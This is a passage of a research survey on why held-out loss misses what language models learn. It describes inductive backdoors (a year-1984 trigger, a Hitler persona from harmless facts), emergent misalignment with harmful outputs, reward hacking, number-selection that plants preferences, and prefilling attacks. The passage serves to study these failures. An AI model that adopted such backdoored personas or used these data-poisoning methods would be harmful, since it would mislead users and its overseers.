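The average loss falls by 90% while the loss on the rarer examples rises by 75%. These examples now account for nearly all of the remaining loss, so further training pushes the model strongly towards correcting them. The push would be much weaker for a behaviour that matters in only one context in a million.

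The smooth loss curves of large models also conceal many sudden changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, recorded the loss on individual tokens of held-out text during more than a hundred training runs. For a typical token, the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped within a short period and then levelled off again. They described each token's loss at time t with an S-shaped curve:

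loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, τ is the moment at the centre of the drop, λ is the drop's steepness and Δ is its size. Many tokens have an early τ, and fewer and fewer have later ones. The sum of these drops reproduces the smooth curve of the average loss.

This explains how a smooth average can coexist with abrupt changes, but not why OLMo3 moved back and forth. Each fitted curve has only one transition, and the same token tended to drop at a similar time in runs with different seeds.

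### Grokking and delayed generalisation

A network's behaviour can change long after its training performance has stopped improving. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this phenomenon its name. They trained a small Transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers. It reached almost perfect accuracy on the training problems within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to do so on the other half.

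Held-out loss does show this change. It rose until about step 100,000, as the network became confidently wrong on the held-out problems, and then fell. The held-out problems were the same kind as the training problems, so learning the general rule had to lower the loss on them.

The change is harder to see when the two rules agree on all held-out data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, studied the question-formation task that Qin and colleagues later used, along with a similar task on verb tenses. Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on ordinary validation sentences stopped improving, and reported less than 20 percent accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Murty and colleagues trained for longer and raised the average to 80 percent.

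In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the same delay in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Benchmark scores in different subjects began to rise at different times, after the loss on related training texts had levelled off. However, they used only ten checkpoints and focused on questions that the model answered correctly from some point until the end of training. This excludes questions on which the model later returned to wrong answers, so the study could not have found swings like those in OLMo3.

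### Can one test predict another?

A checkpoint's tendency to follow surface patterns seems to vary partly independently from task to task, so a few tests may not be enough to detect it. Wen and colleagues call the swings "mode-hopping", which suggests one mode for the whole model, but the correlations they report between tests are mostly low. SST-2 and IMDB are both collections of film reviews, yet the correlation across checkpoints between scores on their flipped-label versions was only 0.43. Between sentiment and topic tests, it was close to zero. Correlations were high between paraphrased versions of the same dataset. They were also generally higher for larger models.

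Still, some checkpoints did well on most of the tests and others did badly on most of them. Wen and colleagues chose a good one, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and a bad one, at 4.9 trillion, and fine-tuned both in the same ways.

| Test after fine-tuning | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA), after training on mathematics | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Resistance to prefilling attacks, after general training with some safety examples | 53% | 21% |

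In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first words of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pre-training checkpoint. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so part of the 6.5-point gap could be chance, but the difference in resistance to attacks is large. The swings also affected out-of-context reasoning and emergent misalignment, two effects of fine-tuning on narrow data. These results are encouraging for choosing a checkpoint with tests that need little compute, although the comparison rests mainly on two checkpoints selected because they were extreme.

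Measures of a model's internal complexity were less useful. If simple solutions generalise better, as simplicity bias suggests, these measures should identify the good checkpoints. Wen and colleagues computed several of them at every layer and kept the layer with the best correlation. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers given the same choice of layers reached 0.4. Good checkpoints could have either a high or a low effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a model's internal activity uses. The result is evidence against these measures as predictors, but not against simplicity bias in general, because they do not measure the length of the shortest description of a rule.

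### Which checkpoint should a developer test?

The final checkpoint is the right one to test before a release. But testing it alone reveals little about the training method, because a slightly earlier or later checkpoint might have followed the other rule. If two models differ on a conflict test, the difference may come from when each developer stopped training rather than from the architecture or the data. Comparing several late checkpoints of each model would help distinguish these explanations.

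Checkpoints that are too far apart can also miss a change. Someone who tested OLMo3 32B on the sums only at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would have measured 81 and 81.7 percent and had no reason to suspect that the score had fallen to zero in between. For the same reason, a good result before a further stage of training does not show that the model will still do well afterward, even if the loss has improved, so developers need to repeat the test. Most of the tests by Wen and colleagues take little compute to repeat, because they only require comparing the probabilities of two short answers.

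## Which unintended rules do language models pick up from fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training after pre-training. A developer might fine-tune a model on medical questions with answers and measure the loss on held-out examples from the same set. The model's answers about cooking or politics don't affect that loss, because every held-out question is medical. Fine-tuning can still change those answers, because a capable model already has many concepts and styles from pre-training, and the new examples may fit more than one of them.

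In some of the experiments below, researchers chose the training data but did not train the model for the wider behaviour that followed. In others, they built the unwanted behaviour into a model on purpose. The second kind of experiment can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it arises in ordinary training.

### Facts that no training example states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between known cities and five places with invented names. One of these, "City 50337", was Paris, but no training example identified it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, so the model could not rely on a nearby city.

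A model could predict these distances by working out where City 50337 is without identifying the city as one it already knew, or by treating City 50337 as another name for Paris. The two approaches could do equally well on held-out distances, but they would lead to different answers about what people eat there.

The average error was 283 kilometres on held-out cities in the usual distance range. The models named the hidden city correctly 56 percent of the time, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 percent when the other options came from neighbouring countries. Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a hidden fact from many training examples and uses it in a different task.

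The same thing happened with other hidden facts. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as x + 14, could often write the function's definition in Python. Others learned how biased a coin was from individual tosses. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions that language models can also infer what behaviour their training is teaching them and describe it when asked.

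Performance on the training task poorly predicted whether a model could state the hidden fact. In one task, each model learned from a random mixture of two unnamed functions. The GPT-3.5 models matched the training distribution almost perfectly but did poorly at identifying the two functions, though still better than the baseline. In three of the tasks, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at predicting held-out examples but was better at answering questions about the hidden facts. In an online discussion of the paper, Treutlein and colleagues reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well models predicted a function on unfamiliar inputs and how well they defined it.

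They suggested that a model learns an internal representation of each invented name that encodes the hidden value. If so, fine-tuning may only need to link "City 50337" to what the model has already learned about Paris. They worried that removing a dangerous fact from training data might leave enough hints for a model to infer it. They thought it unlikely that 2024 models could do this with facts much more complex than these, but expected the ability to improve with model size.

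### Old bird names and a 19th-century persona

A model can also learn to answer like the sort of speaker who would have given the answers in its training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

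The training data fit at least two rules, "use old names for birds" and "answer like someone from the 19th century". The model may have learned the broader rule because pre-training text contains many 19th-century writers but hardly any modern ones who switch to old vocabulary only for birds. The broader rule can use a persona the model already has, while the narrower one needs an exception. This would be consistent with a simplicity bias in which earlier training determines which rules count as simple.

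In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model adopted a Hitler persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. Someone screening the examples one at a time would probably have found nothing to remove.

A third model learned the goals of the good Terminator from the second Terminator film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model adopted the murderous Terminator's goals. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model acquired both the trigger and the response by generalising, not by memorising examples of them. They designed the data to test for such effects, so we cannot infer from the result how often such a backdoor would arise by accident.

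### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the most studied case of narrow data causing a broad change in a model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When given prompts unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity.

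*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the domain of its training data and that does not merely reflect a loss of capability. A model trained on bad medical advice meets this definition if it also starts recommending reckless investments, but not if it only gives more bad medical advice.

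Most experiments train models on deliberately harmful examples, but not on the wider behaviour. Domingues and colleagues also cite cases that began with reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. Some of these occurred in production reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers on the kinds of tasks developers use to train commercial models. These cases are closer to what could happen by accident than training on a dataset full of bad advice is.

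Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produces a broadly misaligned model. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this model with one trained to give bad advice only about medicine, which they produced by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour in other domains. The broadly misaligned model achieved a lower loss on the bad medical advice for a given size of parameter change, and its loss rose less when the researchers disturbed its parameters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability, which may explain why ordinary fine-tuning produces it.

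A developer who chose between these two models by their loss on medical examples would therefore pick the broadly misaligned one. One possible explanation is that the narrow rule includes a condition, "if the question is medical", which can go wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that each training question has one expected bad answer, and that the general model always gives it a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per answer. Suppose the narrow model does the same on 95 percent of the questions, but takes the other 5 percent to be non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01. Its average loss is

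0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 4.605 = 0.330 nats

These few mistakes more than triple the loss, even though all the questions are medical and the general model behaves much worse elsewhere. But this is only a hypothesis, and capable models seldom mistake a medical question for something else. The narrow model also had to satisfy an additional penalty, so it unsurprisingly fitted the medical examples less closely. The stability result is harder to attribute to misjudged questions, and it is consistent with training's tendency to drift towards flatter solutions.

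Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with five learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. They looked for a run that behaved better on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. They found no meaningful example, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested more answers. The search covered one model and one dataset, so it does not rule out a narrow solution that another method could reach.

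In most of the models and datasets studied, lower loss on the training data went with more misalignment outside that data. Loss was informative in these experiments, but a developer who took lower loss as a sign of a better model would have been wrong.

### How robust are the measurements?

The usual test for emergent misalignment has only eight open-ended questions. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment but above 50 on coherence. The percentage of answers counted as misaligned depends on the questions, the rating model and the thresholds.

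What a model learns from fine-tuning can also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, and about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment. Another round of risky advice then failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice did bring the misalignment back. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers claimed. Since they reproduced the basic effect, their results cast more doubt on the quick and lasting reversal than on whether emergent misalignment exists.

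*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. Much of the disagreement came from how they tested the models, because longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment.

Domingues and colleagues tried to measure the effect more reliably, using 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and excluded test items from the same domain as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so fine-tuning on those topics was not enough to cause it.

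To compare behaviours that were already common with rare ones, they divided each increase by the largest increase still possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if deception rises from 60 to 77 percent, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. The average shift across datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's high figure may partly reflect lost capability, since its scores on ordinary tasks fell by nearly 7 percentage points. Qwen3.8's figure may be near zero because the fine-tuning method left unchanged many of the components that combine information across tokens. Neither figure, therefore, simply measures how well the model resists misalignment.

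The old eight-question score tracked the overall amount of change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Like held-out loss, a single misalignment score can be the same for models that behave differently. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 in the shift of at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code had an average score of zero, although their discrimination shift was 0.18.

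### Can the spread be predicted?

Changes outside the training domain are not always erratic. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same behaviour in others. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, and found an approximately straight-line relation after a standard transformation of the two rates:

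Φ⁻¹(rate outside the domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside the domain)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so a rise from 90 to 99 percent is larger on this scale than a rise from 50 to 59. The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour spreads, and α sets the starting level. Each pair of domains had its own line, and models from different families mostly fell close to it.

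The line also helped predict the behaviour of models left out of the fit. It explained a median of 94 percent of the variation in the left-out model's rates for sycophancy, and 67 percent for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on advice about extreme sports and tested on medical questions, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

Common ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly changed the slope. They reduced unsafe advice in other domains mainly by making the model learn less of it in the training domain. Training only the last three layers worked better. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, it gave a slope of 0.37, compared with 0.63 from training only the first three layers.

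For example, suppose that two models give unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time and unsafe do-it-yourself advice 10 percent of the time. If further training raises the medical rate to 90 percent in both, the do-it-yourself rate rises to about 32 percent in a model with a slope of 0.63 and about 21 percent in a model with a slope of 0.37, even though both have learned the medical behaviour equally well. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour was about as common in new domains as in the training domain.

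These results are good evidence that emergent misalignment can follow a regular pattern. But the predictions start from a measured rate of unsafe or sycophantic answers, not from the loss, and someone has to test other domains first to fit the line. A developer who has not thought to look for a 19th-century persona will not have measured the rate that the formula needs.

The starting model can also greatly affect the result of fine-tuning, in ways that its pre-training loss does not show. Wen and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some pre-training checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied such differences under more controlled conditions. They trained 278 small Transformers on geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance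 between two of them. The models differed only in their initial parameters and the order of their data, and their final losses were all within a 5 percent band.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model got 89 percent of held-out examples of this kind right. When the examples combined cities from both groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest pre-training loss were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as a random choice would give.

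The difference came from how the models represented the cities internally. Yang and Park took two models that generalised badly and trained their internal activity to resemble that of one that generalised well. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28 and 27 percent. Training them to copy the good model's output probabilities instead left accuracy at about 7 percent, even though their predictions had become more similar to the good model's. This is an experimental counterpart to parameter non-identifiability, although these models' outputs were similar but not identical. Yang and Park also helped a weaker Pythia language model generalise better by transferring internal representations from a stronger one.

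### Random numbers and favourite animals

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the data contain no pattern to learn. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, each drawn independently and with equal probability. The lowest expected loss on new lists is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats per number, which a model reaches by giving each number a probability of one in a thousand.

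Long and Paulo estimated how training on each number in the lists would affect a model's tendency to name a particular animal as its favourite. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss. With 27 percent left out, the answers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, changed as follows.

| Animal | Named as favourite before training | After leaving out the numbers that worked most against it |
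|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |

When the researchers instead left out the numbers that most favoured elephants, the model almost never named that animal. Leaving out numbers at random made little difference. The method barely worked for some animals, such as polar bears, and worked best on models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token.

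Leaving numbers out makes the remaining training data slightly less random. In the extreme case where the same 270 numbers were always missing, a model could reach a loss of ln 730, or 6.6 nats, on the remaining numbers. But that model would give the missing numbers no probability and so do far worse on complete lists. Long and Paulo chose which numbers to leave out separately at each position in the lists, so the actual pattern was more complicated. In either case, the loss on complete lists cannot fall below ln 1000, and it does not reveal a preference for elephants.

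The experiment extends earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data generated by another model with the trait. In this experiment, no model with the trait generated the data. The effective numbers differed between models, and even between copies of a model trained with different seeds, so they do not seem to have a fixed association with elephants. Long and Paulo call their results preliminary and are unsure why the method works. They also selected the numbers with a target animal in mind. Randomly selected numbers had no effect, which suggests that such a large change would be unlikely to happen by accident.

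### Cues that mark the training distribution

A model's behaviour may also depend on whether a prompt resembles those in its training. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models to have this property. A policy is a way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy varies its response with the kind of prompt. The researchers first trained a small Gemma model to imitate two conditional policies, called Alice and Bob. Every question was labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The model learned to respond as each of them about half the time.

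The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. It learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent with label A and fell from 40 percent to zero with label B, although the underlying questions were the same. Testing on held-out questions with label A would have shown only the improvement. Training on label B had the reverse effect.

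A simplified model explains the mechanism, which *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* also describes. Suppose that each policy i stays fixed and only its weight wᵢ, the probability that the model uses it, can change. If rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training questions and r̄ is the average over all policies, training adjusts a score ηᵢ, from which the weight follows, at the rate

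dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

If Alice and Bob have equal weights and receive rewards of 0.6 and zero, the average reward is 0.3. Alice's score therefore rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The formula does not depend on how either policy behaves with label B.

A policy that answers questions with either label, and is as accurate as Alice on label A, would earn the same reward as Alice in training. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, as long as a third policy earns less, whichever of these two starts with more weight increases its lead. If Alice starts ahead, training favours Alice over the more useful policy, even though it never rewards a refusal.

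A larger version used six labels and twenty policies, each of which answered questions with three of the labels. After training on three labels, the model got about 60 percent of questions with those labels right and none of those with the other three. In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 improved performance for each of those years, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

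These failures are less surprising given that none of the original policies answered questions with every label, and none answered questions labelled 2027. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can select an existing policy without creating a better one, but not that ordinary models contain such policies. Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions artificial and offer them as test cases, much as other researchers have built models with a hidden objective for auditors to find.

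Fine-tuning can also change how ordinary chat models respond to a cue that stays constant in training. In one set of experiments on Qwen models, each prompt had a tag specifying the language of the answer. When the tag was always English in training, the data fitted both "follow the tag" and "always write in English". The original model followed the tag, but after training on another model's English answers, it wrote in English even when the tag was Spanish. When the training tags included English, French and German, it still followed a Spanish tag, as one might expect, since "always write in English" no longer fitted the data.

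Other results were harder to predict. A model trained only with Spanish tags still followed an English one. Training a model to mention plants when asked made it mention plants even when the prompt asked for animals, but the same procedure with elephants and cats did not have this effect.

Some of these models changed their behaviour even when trained on their own answers. A model that produced the training answers already matches their distribution, so the change cannot come from fitting that distribution better. It may come from random variation between training batches, or training may tend to remove distinctions that aren't needed to fit the data. Neither explains all the results, such as why a model stops obeying a language tag but keeps most of its other abilities.

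## How much does a low loss tell us about a model?

Held-out loss has a good record as a general measure of language models, despite what it misses. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. A benchmark stops distinguishing models once they all score close to 100 percent, but loss can keep falling towards a minimum that nobody has yet determined exactly.

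### Equal loss and equal benchmark scores

Some of the most direct evidence that loss indicates how well a model performs comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They trained Transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, using the same training text, architecture and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). A large model reaches a given loss much earlier in training than a small one does. When Du and colleagues compared models at equal loss, the models performed about equally well on a range of benchmarks, regardless of their size or how much data they had seen.

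They also studied emergent abilities, which models seem to acquire suddenly as they grow. On some benchmarks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, which was about 2.2 nats per token for school mathematics and a broad set of exam questions. The loss was therefore a good guide to scores only within the range that earlier models had covered. Someone who had seen only chance scores at losses of 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4 would have had no reason to expect an improvement at 2.2.

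It makes sense that models with equal loss got similar scores in this experiment. Exam questions and word problems resemble text that is fairly common online, and a low loss limits how badly a model can predict common text. The models also shared an architecture and training method, so they presumably had similar inductive biases and tended to learn the same rule where the data fit more than one.

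Another possible reason is that loss and scores have a common cause. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark scores without using the loss at all. The usual procedure predicts the loss from the training budget and then the score from the loss. They fitted the score directly to the budget, C, with the ratio of training tokens to parameters held fixed, and found that a power law describes the logarithm of accuracy well:

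−ln(accuracy) ≈ A / C^α

Here A and α are constants that depend on the benchmark. If a tenfold increase in budget halves the left-hand side, a model family that starts at 50 percent accuracy would reach 71 percent with ten times the budget and 84 percent with a hundred times. Krajewski and colleagues report that this direct method extrapolates better than the older one. As long as developers use the same recipe, a larger budget both lowers the loss and raises the scores, so either can serve as a proxy for the other. That relation could change if developers change the recipe.

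### Why model size can still matter at equal loss

Earlier, in 2022, Liu and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. On simplified data, they produced models with the same minimal loss but different performance on new tasks by training for longer after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm. Larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss, a difference Du and colleagues did not find.

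To explain the effect of size, Liu and colleagues consider a small Transformer embedded in a large one. A large Transformer can compute exactly what a small one does if its extra components contribute nothing to the output. So for every small model at the minimum loss, there is a large model with the same loss and predictions. If large models still do better on new tasks, training must lead them to other solutions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the drift towards flat solutions. A large model can implement all the small model's solutions and many more, some of which may be flatter.

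Both findings can hold because the two studies varied different things. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that a model's benchmark score is

score = 60 − 20 · (loss − 2) + u

where u lies between −1 and 1 and depends on which solution training happened to find. Among models with losses between 2 and 3, the loss changes the score by up to 20 points, and u would be hard to see on a graph. That resembles the comparison by Du and colleagues. Liu and colleagues compared models that all had the minimum loss, so only u was left to vary.

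The tests also differed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new tasks, which can bring out differences in parameters that the original outputs did not show. Du and colleagues tested their models on benchmark questions without fine-tuning them first. Models with equal scores can also give different answers. Two models that each get 600 out of 1,000 questions right may share as few as 200 correct answers, and neither the loss nor the score would show it.

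### Rankings and the spread of token losses

Even as a measure of general capability, the loss is more useful for estimating a model's rough level than for ranking models that are close together. One reason is that accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which do not enter the loss separately. Suppose two models both give the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9 nats each. If the first model gives the most tempting wrong answer a probability of 0.01 and the second gives it 0.03, only the first gets the question right. Over thousands of questions, such differences partly cancel out, but they can easily reverse the order of two models with nearly the same loss.

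*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) examines 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before answering. They range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula relating their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to their loss after pre-training and their release date. The formula fit closely, explaining 90 percent of the variation in scores, but its typical error was still about a third of the scores' standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the typical error would be about 3 points, too large to rank two models that are 2 points apart.

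The average also doesn't show how the loss is spread over tokens. A model with a loss of 1 nat on every token has the same average as one with 0.5 nats on 90 percent of tokens and 5.5 nats on the rest. The first model always gives the right token a probability of 37 percent, while the second usually gives it 61 percent but gives it only 0.4 percent on one token in ten. In the token-by-token curves of Wang and colleagues, a typical token's loss falls abruptly and different tokens' losses fall at different times, which suggests that such unevenness is normal.

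Developers already compute the individual losses to get the average. If they kept those losses, they could see whether a model's remaining errors are mostly in arithmetic, names or legal phrases. This would recover some of the information lost in averaging, but only for contexts that occur in the held-out text.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

How much to infer from loss became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexities of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has been pre-trained but has not yet gone through post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant or agent. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a good predictor on a very large amount of data.

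A good predictor is equivalent to a good compressor. If a model gives a text the probability q, a suitable code can store that text in about −log₂ q bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. The last column of the table converts three of OpenAI's figures into the space a million tokens would take.

| Base model | Log-perplexity (nats per token) | Perplexity | A million tokens compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
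| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 179 kilobytes |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 164 kilobytes |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 137 kilobytes |

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal by Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70. He suggests that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. An example of such a milestone would be a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

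The proposal has substantial caveats. Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current alignment auditing methods to work less well on such models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI also acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out data.

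Pachocki's uncertainty about the new capabilities is consistent with the thresholds that Du and colleagues found. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A developer can forecast next year's loss quite well and still have little idea which new capabilities a model with that loss will have.

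In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the nonprofit evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published log-perplexity values. The values fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

At the faster rate, a developer whose model is at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, the same improvements would take from 2.7 to 3.6 years. The faster rate is estimated from less than a year of models, so these projections are very uncertain. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same values plotted against the computing power used for training. That graph would help show how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

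### Tokenisers, small test sets and code

A common limit on loss works only if the same number means the same thing at every company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 on a file. A second model that predicts the file equally well, but whose tokeniser produces 30 percent more tokens, would have a log-perplexity of 0.76/1.3, or about 0.58. It would appear to have already passed the 0.68 to 0.70 window.

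Measuring loss per byte removes the effect of the tokeniser, and Ivanov normalised the losses of his 19 models so that they did not depend on it. Losses are still not comparable if companies measure them on different text, and OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not the levels. Even the slopes need care if loss is measured per token, because a tokeniser that produces 30 percent more tokens for the same text makes each year's fall in loss 23 percent smaller.

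The tokeniser may also be a problem within OpenAI's series. OpenAI switched to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the new tokeniser needed 3 percent fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token would rise by nearly 0.03, which is more than a year's improvement at the older rate. The curve would then look flatter between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than it should.

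The small test set matters mainly when the differences in loss between models are small. If the loss per token has a standard deviation of 2 nats, a million independent tokens give a standard error of 0.002. Comparing models on the same text reduces the error, because hard tokens tend to be hard for all of them. Sampling error could affect the comparison of two models that differ by 0.002, but the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is 75 times that difference.

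The choice of text is a more serious concern. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Recent models train on more code, so they may have improved faster on code than on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Ivanov's main result hardly changed whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other material. This supports the link between perplexity and capability in open-weight models, but it does not show that OpenAI's curve would have the same bend on web text, which only OpenAI can easily check.

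### What does base-model loss leave out?

Critics most often object that OpenAI's measure covers only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its loss curve as well. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, the first being that it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning.

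The figures that oaoage reproduces from Anthropic's article show how large these gains can be. AECI is an index of general capability.

| Model | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are also close together on OpenAI's curve, although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move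 to reasoning models.

None of this contradicts Du and colleagues, whose comparisons held the training method fixed. This problem also differs from non-identifiability. The 0.902 for o3 applies to its base model, which users never talk to. Reinforcement learning then changes the parameters, so the figure is no better a guide to the released model than a measurement taken before any other long stage of training.

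Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models happens without any change in base-model loss. His formula has the form

capability score ≈ a + b · log-perplexity + c · release date

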